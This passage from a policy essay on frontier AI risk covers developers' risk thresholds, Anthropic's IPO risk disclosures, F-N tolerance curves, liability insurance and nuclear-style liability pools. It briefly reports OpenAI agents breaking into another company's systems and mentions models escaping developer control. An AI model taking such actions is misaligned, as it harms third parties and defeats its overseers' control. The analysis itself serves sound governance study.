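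| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Capability | Estimates for most categories, no published limit |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm, no amount given | Capability | Refers to expected harm, no figure |
| EU Code of Practice | Harm to public health, safety and society | Capability, with risk estimates optional | Estimates required, may be in words, no limit set |

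Developers have good reasons to base thresholds on capabilities. A laboratory can test whether a model finds security flaws, but no test measures the yearly chance that someone will use it to start a pandemic. A capability threshold also takes effect before anyone has been hurt. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal goes further toward what is easy to measure. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants industry-wide limits that developers may pass only once they have sufficient safeguards, and it suggests setting them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is much easier to measure than danger, but the public cannot learn from a perplexity limit how much danger the industry considers acceptable.

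### Limits that depend on other companies

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". It dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic explains that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

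The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases and notes that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026), but that freedom does not limit the risk it will take.

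Suppose five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 1 in 200. If one stops, the total falls only to about 1 in 250, and it could even rise if the other four take over its customers and have worse safeguards. One company's pause might therefore achieve little. But all five can use this argument to justify continuing, and if they do, the total stays at about 1 in 200 even if society would accept only 1 in 1,000.

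Anthropic's reasoning differs from limited liability because it is about society's losses, but it also allows a company to accept a risk that society would not. The policy has some protections against this. Anthropic must say so when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

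OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### What Anthropic tells investors

The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes many of the same dangers to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, says that 93 of the 335 pages cover risk factors. Anthropic writes there that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to accidents,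 new regulation and damage to its reputation, and so "could adversely affect our business". A serious accident at another company could also hurt Anthropic by turning the public against the whole industry.

American securities law requires companies to tell investors what could make their shares lose value, so the filing treats the end of humanity as a business risk. It is written for investors, not for people who own no shares but might die in an AI accident. It therefore describes dangers along the horizontal axis of the firm loss curve, while the safety policy describes them along the horizontal axis of the social loss curve. Neither document proves which curve guides the company's decisions.

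The blogger thezvi points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds perform identically. Shareholders' losses stop growing much earlier, once the company is insolvent. thezvi also complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger. That is a fair criticism of the tone, but a company can describe every risk to its shareholders accurately and still leave out most of the harm to everyone else.

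According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns in one passage of the filing that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the entire insurance industry.

### Which losses the budgets follow

A company can write its safety framework in terms of harm to society but base its safety budget on its own potential losses. Anthropic's draft prospectus suggests some pressure to do this. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said that it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, but Anthropic said separately that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample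 week in July.

That figure is hard to interpret because some safety research makes models more reliable, which customers will pay for, and some prevents accidents whose damages the company could afford. Neither kind is evidence that the company is spending money to prevent losses larger than it could pay.

The recent pauses are better evidence that safety concerns can override commercial ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring now adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time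 to meet its safety standards.

But a company that cared only about its own losses might have paused too. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and a second such incident could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers.

A clearer test would be spending that reduces harm the company could never pay for, like the earlier $50 million measure that cut the harm of an accident from $2 trillion to $500 billion. The frameworks contain measures of this kind. OpenAI says it will contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the Critical level in biology. Anthropic plans to recommend policies for detecting and responding early to attacks with new weapons. Neither company says how much it will spend on these plans. If they published what they spend, outsiders would have much better evidence of whether the companies budget for other people's losses or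 only their own.

### Why limits in words are hard to test

A limit without numbers can be hard to enforce even when everyone has read it. In February 2026, OpenAI classed its model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that safety experts claimed the company then failed to add the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. In the framework, that phrase appears in the description of the danger, but the list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. The critics' reading seems more natural to me, but the wording allows both.

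OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm has a similar problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Reducing a risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 might be sufficient or far too little, and the framework doesn't specify which. Anthropic publishes a separate list of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes them as "no hard commitments".

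People at these companies sometimes give numbers in public. Hindustan Times reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called even a 10 percent risk of human extinction from AI by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent within the next ten years. These statements may not conflict, because they cover different periods. If the risk is constant, 10 percent by the end of 2030 is about 2.4 percent a year, while 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year. A risk tolerance needs both a highest acceptable probability and a period, and Altman didn't say whether he would accept 5 percent or 1 percent.

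### Limits that fall as deaths rise

Engineers in other dangerous industries have worked with numerical limits for decades. In *Siting Criteria* (1967), the British nuclear safety expert F. R. Farmer proposed a line that set the highest acceptable frequency for each size of radioactive release. A release ten times as large had to be about 30 times less frequent.

Later limits are set directly in numbers of deaths. A frequency-number (F-N) curve is a social loss curve with deaths on the horizontal axis, and it shows how often an activity is expected to kill N or more people. The British Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this point into a line on which ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. The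 highest accepted frequency is then 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 or more deaths and 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 or more.

Dutch guidelines for industrial sites are much stricter. They allow a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of ten or more deaths, and the allowed chance falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths, so the figure for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion. The two neighboring countries differ by a factor of 10,000 on accidents of that size, and neither figure automatically applies to AI.

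A developer could draw the same kind of graph, plotting the harm its activity might do to everyone, well past the developer's insolvency point, alongside the developer's own loss curve. The next table applies this to the running example with the thickest tail (a = 0.5) and an insolvency point of $100 billion. It treats all the harm as deaths valued at $13 million each and uses the extended British line as the limit.

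| Harm | Equivalent in deaths | Accepted yearly chance | Yearly chance of at least this much harm | Yearly chance that the company loses this much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 77 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| $10 billion | 770 | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 320 |
| $100 billion | 7,700 | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | 77,000 | 1 in 7.7 million | 1 in 3,200 | 0 |
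| $10 trillion | 770,000 | 1 in 77 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

The example company exceeds the limit by a factor of 77 at $1 billion and 7,700 at $10 trillion. The last column doesn't show the two worst violations. The table also shows that the tolerance curve in the earlier example was lenient, since it allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 billion of harm, 770 times the chance on the British line.

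In Britain, an operator must stay under the limit and also keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Under that rule, the $100 billion company would have to take both of the $50 million measures described earlier, since they are worth $200 million and $150 million a year to society. The rule applies to the company's budget as well as to its stated tolerance.

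Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these limits can produce inconsistent decisions. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant would kill 100 people and is 10 percent more likely than the British line allows. The plant fails, with an average of 0.011 deaths a year. Another plant passes because it is just below the line for every number of deaths up to a million, but it kills an average of 0.14 people a year, 13 times as many. A regulator could reject the second plant by also limiting the expected number of deaths.

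British regulators designed their limit for a single industrial site. If each of five AI developers received the same limit, the industry could pose five times the accepted risk. One limit for the whole industry, divided among the companies, would be better. It would also answer Anthropic's objection that a single company cannot control the total.

AI might bring benefits that a chemical plant does not, and society might reasonably accept more risk in return. That is a reason to set a higher limit on risk, but people outside the company would bear most of the harm and should have a say in what the limit is.

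### Proposals for numerical AI limits

The obvious objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants to write safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It warns that these will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before.

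Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, suggest a compromise in which companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when they decide about a particular model. The decision would still rest on something testers can measure, but the company would have to explain why it put the threshold where it did.

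Under the British line, a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people is acceptable. Suppose ten groups try such an attack each year. Each group's chance of success must then stay at or below about 1 in 100 million, which is too small for any experiment to measure. But if an attack has four independent steps, and a group has a 1 percent chance of completing each, its overall chance is 1 in 100 million. Researchers can study how much a model helps with a single step. If the model raises every group's chance from 1 to 2 percent on all four steps, the risk becomes 16 times the limit.

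Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) take this approach to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They model nine kinds of attack, break each into steps, and use experts' estimates and test results to compare the harm with and without help from AI. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose that developers first state their risk tolerance, preferably in numbers. Developers would then turn it into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for how dangerous a model is and one for how effective its safeguards must be at that level of danger.

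Estimates of this kind could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the steps of a real attack are not independent. If the estimate for the company in the table were ten times too high, its true risk would still be at least seven times the limit at every size of harm. For a company close to the limit, an error that large would determine whether its estimated risk was above or below the limit, and the company would have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

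Outside estimates would help with this. Anthropic already requires independent reviewers to comment publicly on its risk reports, but only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Anthropic could ask those reviewers to give their own ranges for the yearly chance of 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths.

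## Liability insurance

Liability insurance pays the damages a company owes to other people. To set a price, an insurer that covers a developer has to estimate the yearly chance of an accident. It has a stronger reason than an outside reviewer to get the estimate right, because it loses money if the figure is too low. Premiums could therefore make a developer pay in advance for harm too large for it to cover afterwards.

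### How a premium brings back the missing losses

Suppose the $100 billion company has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. Its owners expect to lose $20 million a year, and other people bear the remaining $380 million of expected harm. Suppose the law then makes the company carry $1.9 trillion of insurance, enough to cover everything it could not pay itself. An insurer that charged exactly what it expected to pay out would set the yearly premium at $380 million. The company would then face the whole $400 million expected cost, most of it as a regular bill.

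If the premium falls when the company becomes safer, both of the earlier $50 million measures are worth buying. Halving the chance of the accident to 1 in 10,000 would cut the premium by $190 million and the owners' own expected loss by $10 million. Reducing the harm from $2 trillion to $500 billion would then cut the premium by another $150 million, because the insurer would pay $400 billion after an accident instead of $1.9 trillion.

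A company that cannot pay for the harm it might do will not voluntarily buy liability insurance. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who has a 10 percent chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, the person expects to lose $1,000. With $1,000 of cover, the person pays a $100 premium and still has a 10 percent chance of losing the remaining $9,900, for an expected cost of $1,090. The buyer gets nothing for the premium because the insurer's money would go to victims for harm the buyer could not have paid for anyway.

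Developers buy some insurance, partly because business customers insist on it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. This fits Shavell's argument. Anthropic could pay a claim of a few billion dollars from its cash, so insurance would save its owners money after an accident of that size. The owners would have no such reason to insure against harm far beyond what the company could pay.

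Insurance also does little without liability, because an insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a draft policy report for California, makes this objection to the draft's suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. Suppose the company had full insurance, but victims could prove their case after only one accident in five. Halving the chance of the accident would then save the company $40 million a year instead of $200 million, so it would not spend the $50 million.

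Insurers can also reduce their payments without making anyone safer. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some cyber insurers supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was hacked, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. This helps the company in court but makes it less likely to learn what went wrong.

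Liability insurance may also fail to cover late claims. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains that policies covering a company's professional errors typically pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. Victims who discover the harm after the company has closed may therefore have no policy to claim against.

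### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets

The law could bar anyone with less than a minimum amount of assets from a dangerous activity, instead of requiring insurance. In his 2005 paper, Shavell compares this rule with one that lets people make up the shortfall with insurance.

A minimum asset requirement keeps out those with the least to lose, who would take the least care. It doesn't make anyone who meets it more careful, and it keeps out some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks. Shavell proves that the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. In the earlier example, where each $20 million a year spent on care halves the chance of a $2 trillion accident, a strictly liable company needs $1.28 trillion in assets before it spends the right amount. A minimum that high would exclude most AI developers, including some that could operate safely.

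If insurance is compulsory and insurers can observe how careful their customers are, insurers charge careful customers less. Customers then take as much care as if they owned assets equal to the required coverage. In that case, the best insurance requirement works better than the best asset requirement. For companies that endanger strangers, Shavell favors requiring coverage for the whole harm, provided the companies can borrow against their future profits to pay the premium.

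If an insurer can't observe how careful its customers are, it charges careful and careless customers the same premium, and insurance makes them less careful. Someone with $200,000 who causes $100,000 of harm would pay all of it without insurance, but only $20,000 with $80,000 of cover. Even someone the accident would bankrupt with or without insurance has slightly less to lose after paying the premium.

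Shavell gives an example in which minimum assets are then the better rule. Some people own 50 and others own 20, and an accident does 100 of harm. Taking care costs 2.49 and lowers the chance of an accident from 15 to 10 percent. The richer people take care because it saves them 5 percent of 50 on average, or 2.5. A minimum of 50 keeps the poorer people out, and the richer ones still take care. An insurance requirement strict enough to deter the poorer people would force the richer ones to buy cover too. After paying the premium, they would have about 46 left to lose, so care would save them only 2.3 and they would stop taking it.

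When the accident is very rare, the premium is small compared with the company's assets. It hardly affects how much care the company takes, but it can still affect whether the company goes ahead with the activity. The table applies full insurance at a fair price to the $100 billion company in the example where each $20 million spent halves the chance of the accident.

| Rule | Yearly spending on care | Company goes ahead if the activity is worth more than |
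|---|---|---|
| Strict liability without insurance | $40 million | $65 million a year |
| Full insurance, insurer can't observe care | $40 million | $540 million a year |
| Full insurance, insurer observes care | $120 million | $151 million a year |

An insurer that could not observe care would charge $475 million for $1.9 trillion of cover, enough to make the company give up the earlier activity worth $100 million a year. But the company would also give up an activity worth $300 million that would be well worth doing with proper care. The company would make the right decision about both activities only if the insurer could observe care.

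*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that the better rule may depend on the kind of care a company takes. It cites research by Chulyoung Kim and Paul Koh suggesting that compulsory insurance may work better when a company mainly controls the size of the harm.

### Why a captive adds no money

A captive is an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. If the $100 billion company moves $20 billion into a captive, victims can still collect no more than $100 billion in total, and the owners have no more to lose than before. Victims might get a larger share of that money if the law stopped lenders and suppliers from claiming the captive's funds, but the owners would still save nothing by reducing damage that remained above $100 billion.

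Captives are common among large companies. They avoid an insurer's profit margin, have lower overheads and let the company share less information with outsiders. A captive can buy insurance of its own, but the extra money for victims then comes from the outside insurer.

A captive is also a poor check on its parent. An independent insurer can refuse to cover a system it considers too dangerous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that a captive will insure its parent even if outsiders think the risk is too high. It also predicts that a resulting fall in the captive's credit rating will matter little to it, because it has no other customers.

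### What insurers will sell

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower, according to Carrier Management (2025). OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself, and had discussed creating a captive insurer. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that Anthropic was also considering using investors' money. Most of the lawsuits against the two companies were not about catastrophes. Authors and newspapers, for example, were suing OpenAI over copyright.

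A year later, insurers offered little more. Munich Re, one of the largest companies that insure other insurers, sells a policy against errors by AI models, but Hindustan Times reports that the policy pays at most $50 million. That is 0.25% of the $20 billion that Trout treats as the most cover any company can buy.

Many insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. One, described in National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, excludes AI-related bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims from a company's general liability policy. Another, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, still covers physical harm but excludes claims such as defamation. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance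 Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026.

An insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers in October 2026 that exclusions would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposed them.

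More than 90 percent of insured AI risk is still in policies that don't mention AI, according to the broker Aon. Courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous, so many of these policies may pay for ordinary accidents. They are much less likely to pay for a catastrophe. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

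Insurers worry most about many customers having losses at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. A fault in a model that thousands of companies use would be much harder to absorb, because they could all claim together. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), a study of AI incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings, identifies five ways AI losses could build up across types of insurance. RAND also found that most incidents so far involved misinformation and that lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property, so insurers can't learn much from these records about how to price a catastrophe.

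Insurers use nine standard criteria to decide whether they can insure a risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that a 2025 study by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, found that generative AI fails three of these criteria and strains five more.

Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, and that insurers may also lack the "expertise" to cover one, as quoted by the National Law Review. Insurers say much the same, which makes the warning more credible, since companies selling shares have good reason to warn investors about everything. More capital would increase insurers' capacity, but they would still need to learn how to price the risk.

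### How much of the missing tail insurance could reach

Even the $20 billion limit is small compared with the harm the company cannot pay for. The next table shows the share of the missing tail that insurers would pay if different amounts of cover were added to the $100 billion insolvency point in the running example. The $300 million is OpenAI's reported cover, and the $2 billion is the amount Trout proposes to make compulsory. The $1.1 trillion is roughly the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers, meaning their assets minus their liabilities.

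| Added cover | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 0.3% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| $2 billion | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| $1.1 trillion | 93% | 54% | 27% |

Insurance works best when the tail is thinnest (a = 2), but it is least needed there because the company already pays for 99.5 percent of its expected harm. When the tail is thickest (a = 0.5), even a policy that used up the industry's whole surplus would leave almost three-quarters of the missing tail uncovered. No regulator would allow such a policy, since the same surplus has to back home, car and hurricane insurance.

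The effect on the company's decisions is just as small. With $20 billion of cover and a premium that rises and falls with the risk, lowering the chance of a $2 trillion accident by 1 in 10,000 would save the company $12 million a year instead of $10 million, so it would still decline to pay $50 million to do so. Reducing the harm from $2 trillion to $500 billion would still save it nothing, because the insurer would pay out $20 billion in either case. The company would need $400 billion of cover before it would choose to lower the chance of the accident, and $900 billion before it would choose to reduce the harm.

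These figures assume a fair premium, but insurers would charge much more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws on conversations with insurers and expects a few of them to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. It expects almost none to sell cover much above $500 million. In the running example, a $300 million policy that paid before the company did would have a 1 percent yearly chance of a claim, so a fair premium would be $3 million a year. At the quoted rates, it would cost $18 million to $30 million. A high price might discourage the company from dangerous work, but it rewards care only if the price falls when the company becomes safer.

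### Whether insurers would make developers safer

Besides setting premiums, insurers can inspect their customers, refuse to cover the careless ones and pay for safety research. People who expect insurers to regulate AI are relying on these powers as much as on premiums.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the same hopes failed in cybersecurity. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the cyber insurance market grow, believing insurers would learn which defenses worked and give discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but most insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which could establish that a company encrypted its data but not how well. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many excluded the worst risks, such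 as attacks by foreign states.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect the same of AI insurance. Insurers have little data on past losses, the technology changes quickly, and a thorough inspection costs money that a competitor can save by not inspecting. If safer developers pay the same premium as others, insurance gives them no incentive to spend money on safety. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require audits, tests and reports of harm instead. They note that California's 2025 law requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, while the version that the governor vetoed in 2024 focused more on liability.

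Trout is more hopeful. He first asks whether companies already have poor incentives to be careful, since only then can insurance improve them. He then asks whether insurers would do enough to outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. He thinks AI developers clearly have poor incentives to prevent catastrophes, because they are racing each other and are overconfident. Whether insurers would do enough depends on how the law sets up the market.

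Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably gain from a requirement to buy cover. He says that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout wrote with Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, who founded the company, makes the same case for a general audience. Several of the other insurance executives who comment on AI in the press also sell cover. Their arguments deserve the same scrutiny as anyone else's, but their estimates of how well insurers can judge AI risk need closer scrutiny.

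Trout concedes much of the criticism about pricing, but replies that a premium based on a company's size and the scale of its business still makes dangerous activity more expensive. This agrees with Shavell's model, in which an insurer that can't observe care can still discourage excessive activity. But the premium has to be large enough to change what a company does. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 4,000 a year, a fair annual premium for $2 billion of cover is $500,000, which is too small to influence a large developer.

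Trout also replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic defenses that every customer must have. AI insurers have begun to look more closely too. Help Net Security reports that they ask developers for test results and records of human oversight, and Carrier Management (2026) describes insurers that assess each model separately. These checks suit frequent errors, which an insurer can count by running the model many times, but no number of ordinary tests will measure a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe. A developer's answers can also become promises that the insurer later uses to deny a claim, and the victims may then lose the cover.

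Trout's best example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its premiums on what it finds. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate a risk with little past data when they have a lot of money at stake. It is weaker evidence that they made the plants safer, because government inspectors also inspected them.

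Trout proposes a narrow and deep insurance requirement. It would apply only to the few most advanced developers and only to specified catastrophes, but each developer would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, the insurer would need a high credit rating, and captive insurers would not count. He contrasts this with a broad and shallow requirement of about $100 million for many companies and all kinds of harm. Under the broad requirement, insurers would compete for customers, wait to learn the right price from claims, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

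A narrow requirement would focus an insurer's attention, but a $2 billion cap on its payout limits its incentives much as insolvency limits the company's. If a $2 trillion accident becomes less likely by 1 in 10,000 a year, the insurer's expected payout falls by only $200,000 a year. If the harm from the accident falls to $500 billion, the insurer saves nothing, because it still pays the full $2 billion. It has more reason to prevent smaller disasters. In the running example with the thickest tail, it would expect to pay about $18 million a year on a $2 billion policy that paid before the company did, mostly because of the 1 percent chance of harm above $1 billion.

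Trout suspects that beyond some level of damage, having more at stake would not change anyone's precautions much. That is plausible for safeguards that prevent accidents of every size, such as those that keep a dangerous model from escaping its developer's control, but less so for spending on vaccines or emergency response, which might reduce a $2 trillion disaster to a $500 billion one. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would want the safeguards but would have no financial reason to ask for the vaccines or emergency response.

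If courts judge negligence by what is normal in the industry, an insurer that covers every developer may want that standard to stay low, since a higher one would make more of its customers liable. Trout therefore favors strict liability for these catastrophes.

He accepts that ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell the $2 billion policies. Developers would have to insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would have to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly.

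## Industry pools and the state as insurer

The Price-Anderson Act makes the owners of American nuclear power plants help pay for one another's accidents. Congress passed it in 1957, when no insurer would fully cover a nuclear plant and investors were unwilling to build one without a limit on what they might owe. Most proposals to bring in money from outside a single AI developer and its insurer are partly based on this law.

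### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of insurance against harm to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million, or 0.2 percent of the cover. A few insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent for AI catastrophe cover, roughly 30 to 45 times that rate.

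If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay equal shares of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge can raise that limit to $166 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the insurance and the owners' payments together total up to $16.3 billion for one accident. The owners pay only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

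A promise to pay later is worth little if the company may be bankrupt by then. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires each owner to prove every year that it could pay, for example with a bank's letter of credit or accounts showing it could have the money available within three months. If an owner still fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and suspend its license.

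The companies owe nothing above $16.3 billion. Congress then decides whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the law does not specify where the money would come from.

No accident has used up the $500 million of insurance, so nobody knows how well the shared payments would work. The costliest accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million.

### A subsidy that can also help victims

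The 2011 Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion, about half that amount. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it lowers the industry's insurance costs and spares it the worst losses. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

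Both sides have a point. Suppose a company with one reactor, $10 billion in assets and no debts or insurance does $90 billion of damage. Without the law, the victims could collect $10 billion. Under the law they collect $16.3 billion, but the company that caused the accident pays only $166 million of it, the same as every other reactor owner. If the company had $30 billion in assets, the victims would collect more without the law.

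The limit thus replaces insolvency as the point where the company stops bearing losses. Harm above $16.3 billion stays in the missing tail, however rich the industry is. The limit depends on inflation, the available insurance and the number of reactors, but not on how much harm an accident could do. When a reactor leaves the scheme, the limit falls by $166 million.

The law also changes who has a reason to prevent the accident. If the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000, preventing it would save the $10 billion company $1 million a year in expected damages without the law, but only $16,600 under it. (The company would also lose its reactor in either case.) The owners of the other 94 reactors would together save about $1.6 million a year. The industry now has more reason to prevent the accident than the company had without the law, but this helps only if the other owners can make the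 company act.

### A capped liability rule for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar law for AI. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and no other company would be liable, even if a customer had been running the model. Holding only one company liable would save on lawsuits and stop insurers from having to cover the same accident for several companies. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance.

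Trout argues that a liability cap can make a developer bear more of the harm. Insolvency already caps liability, so a legal cap well above what the company could pay, with compulsory insurance up to that cap, puts more money at stake than unlimited liability does. The argument is correct as long as the cap exceeds the company's own resources. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which a higher cap would probably not make developers more careful. A cap at that level would reduce what victims could collect from a developer that could pay more by itself.

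Trout's view that more liability would not lead to more care is also doubtful. In the earlier example, where each $20 million a year spent on care halves the chance of a $2 trillion accident, a developer with $100 billion at stake spends $40 million. If insurance raised the stake to $200 billion, and the insurer could observe care, the developer would spend $60 million. The best amount for society is $120 million. The example assumes that more spending keeps reducing the risk, which may not be true for some dangers. Trout expects that a higher cap would mainly make developers do less of the dangerous activity. But a developer that doesn't pay for the harm it causes does too much of that activity, so the reduction would partly be a benefit.

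The proposal also needs a source of money. If a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, private insurers could supply only a fifth of the $100 billion this developer would need.

### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when an AI developer causes a catastrophe and runs out of money, its rivals should pay the remaining damages. American states have a similar arrangement for insurers, in which the surviving companies contribute when one fails.

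Suppose five developers are each worth $100 billion, and one does $2 trillion of harm. Today the victims could collect $100 billion. Under Friedman's rule they could collect $500 billion, or a quarter of the harm, and all five developers would be bankrupt.

The company that caused the accident would still have as much reason to be careful, because its rivals pay only after it has lost everything. Friedman also considers making rivals pay sooner, in case the company is close to a safety breakthrough and worth saving. The company would then have less to lose, though Friedman suggests making it repay the money over time.

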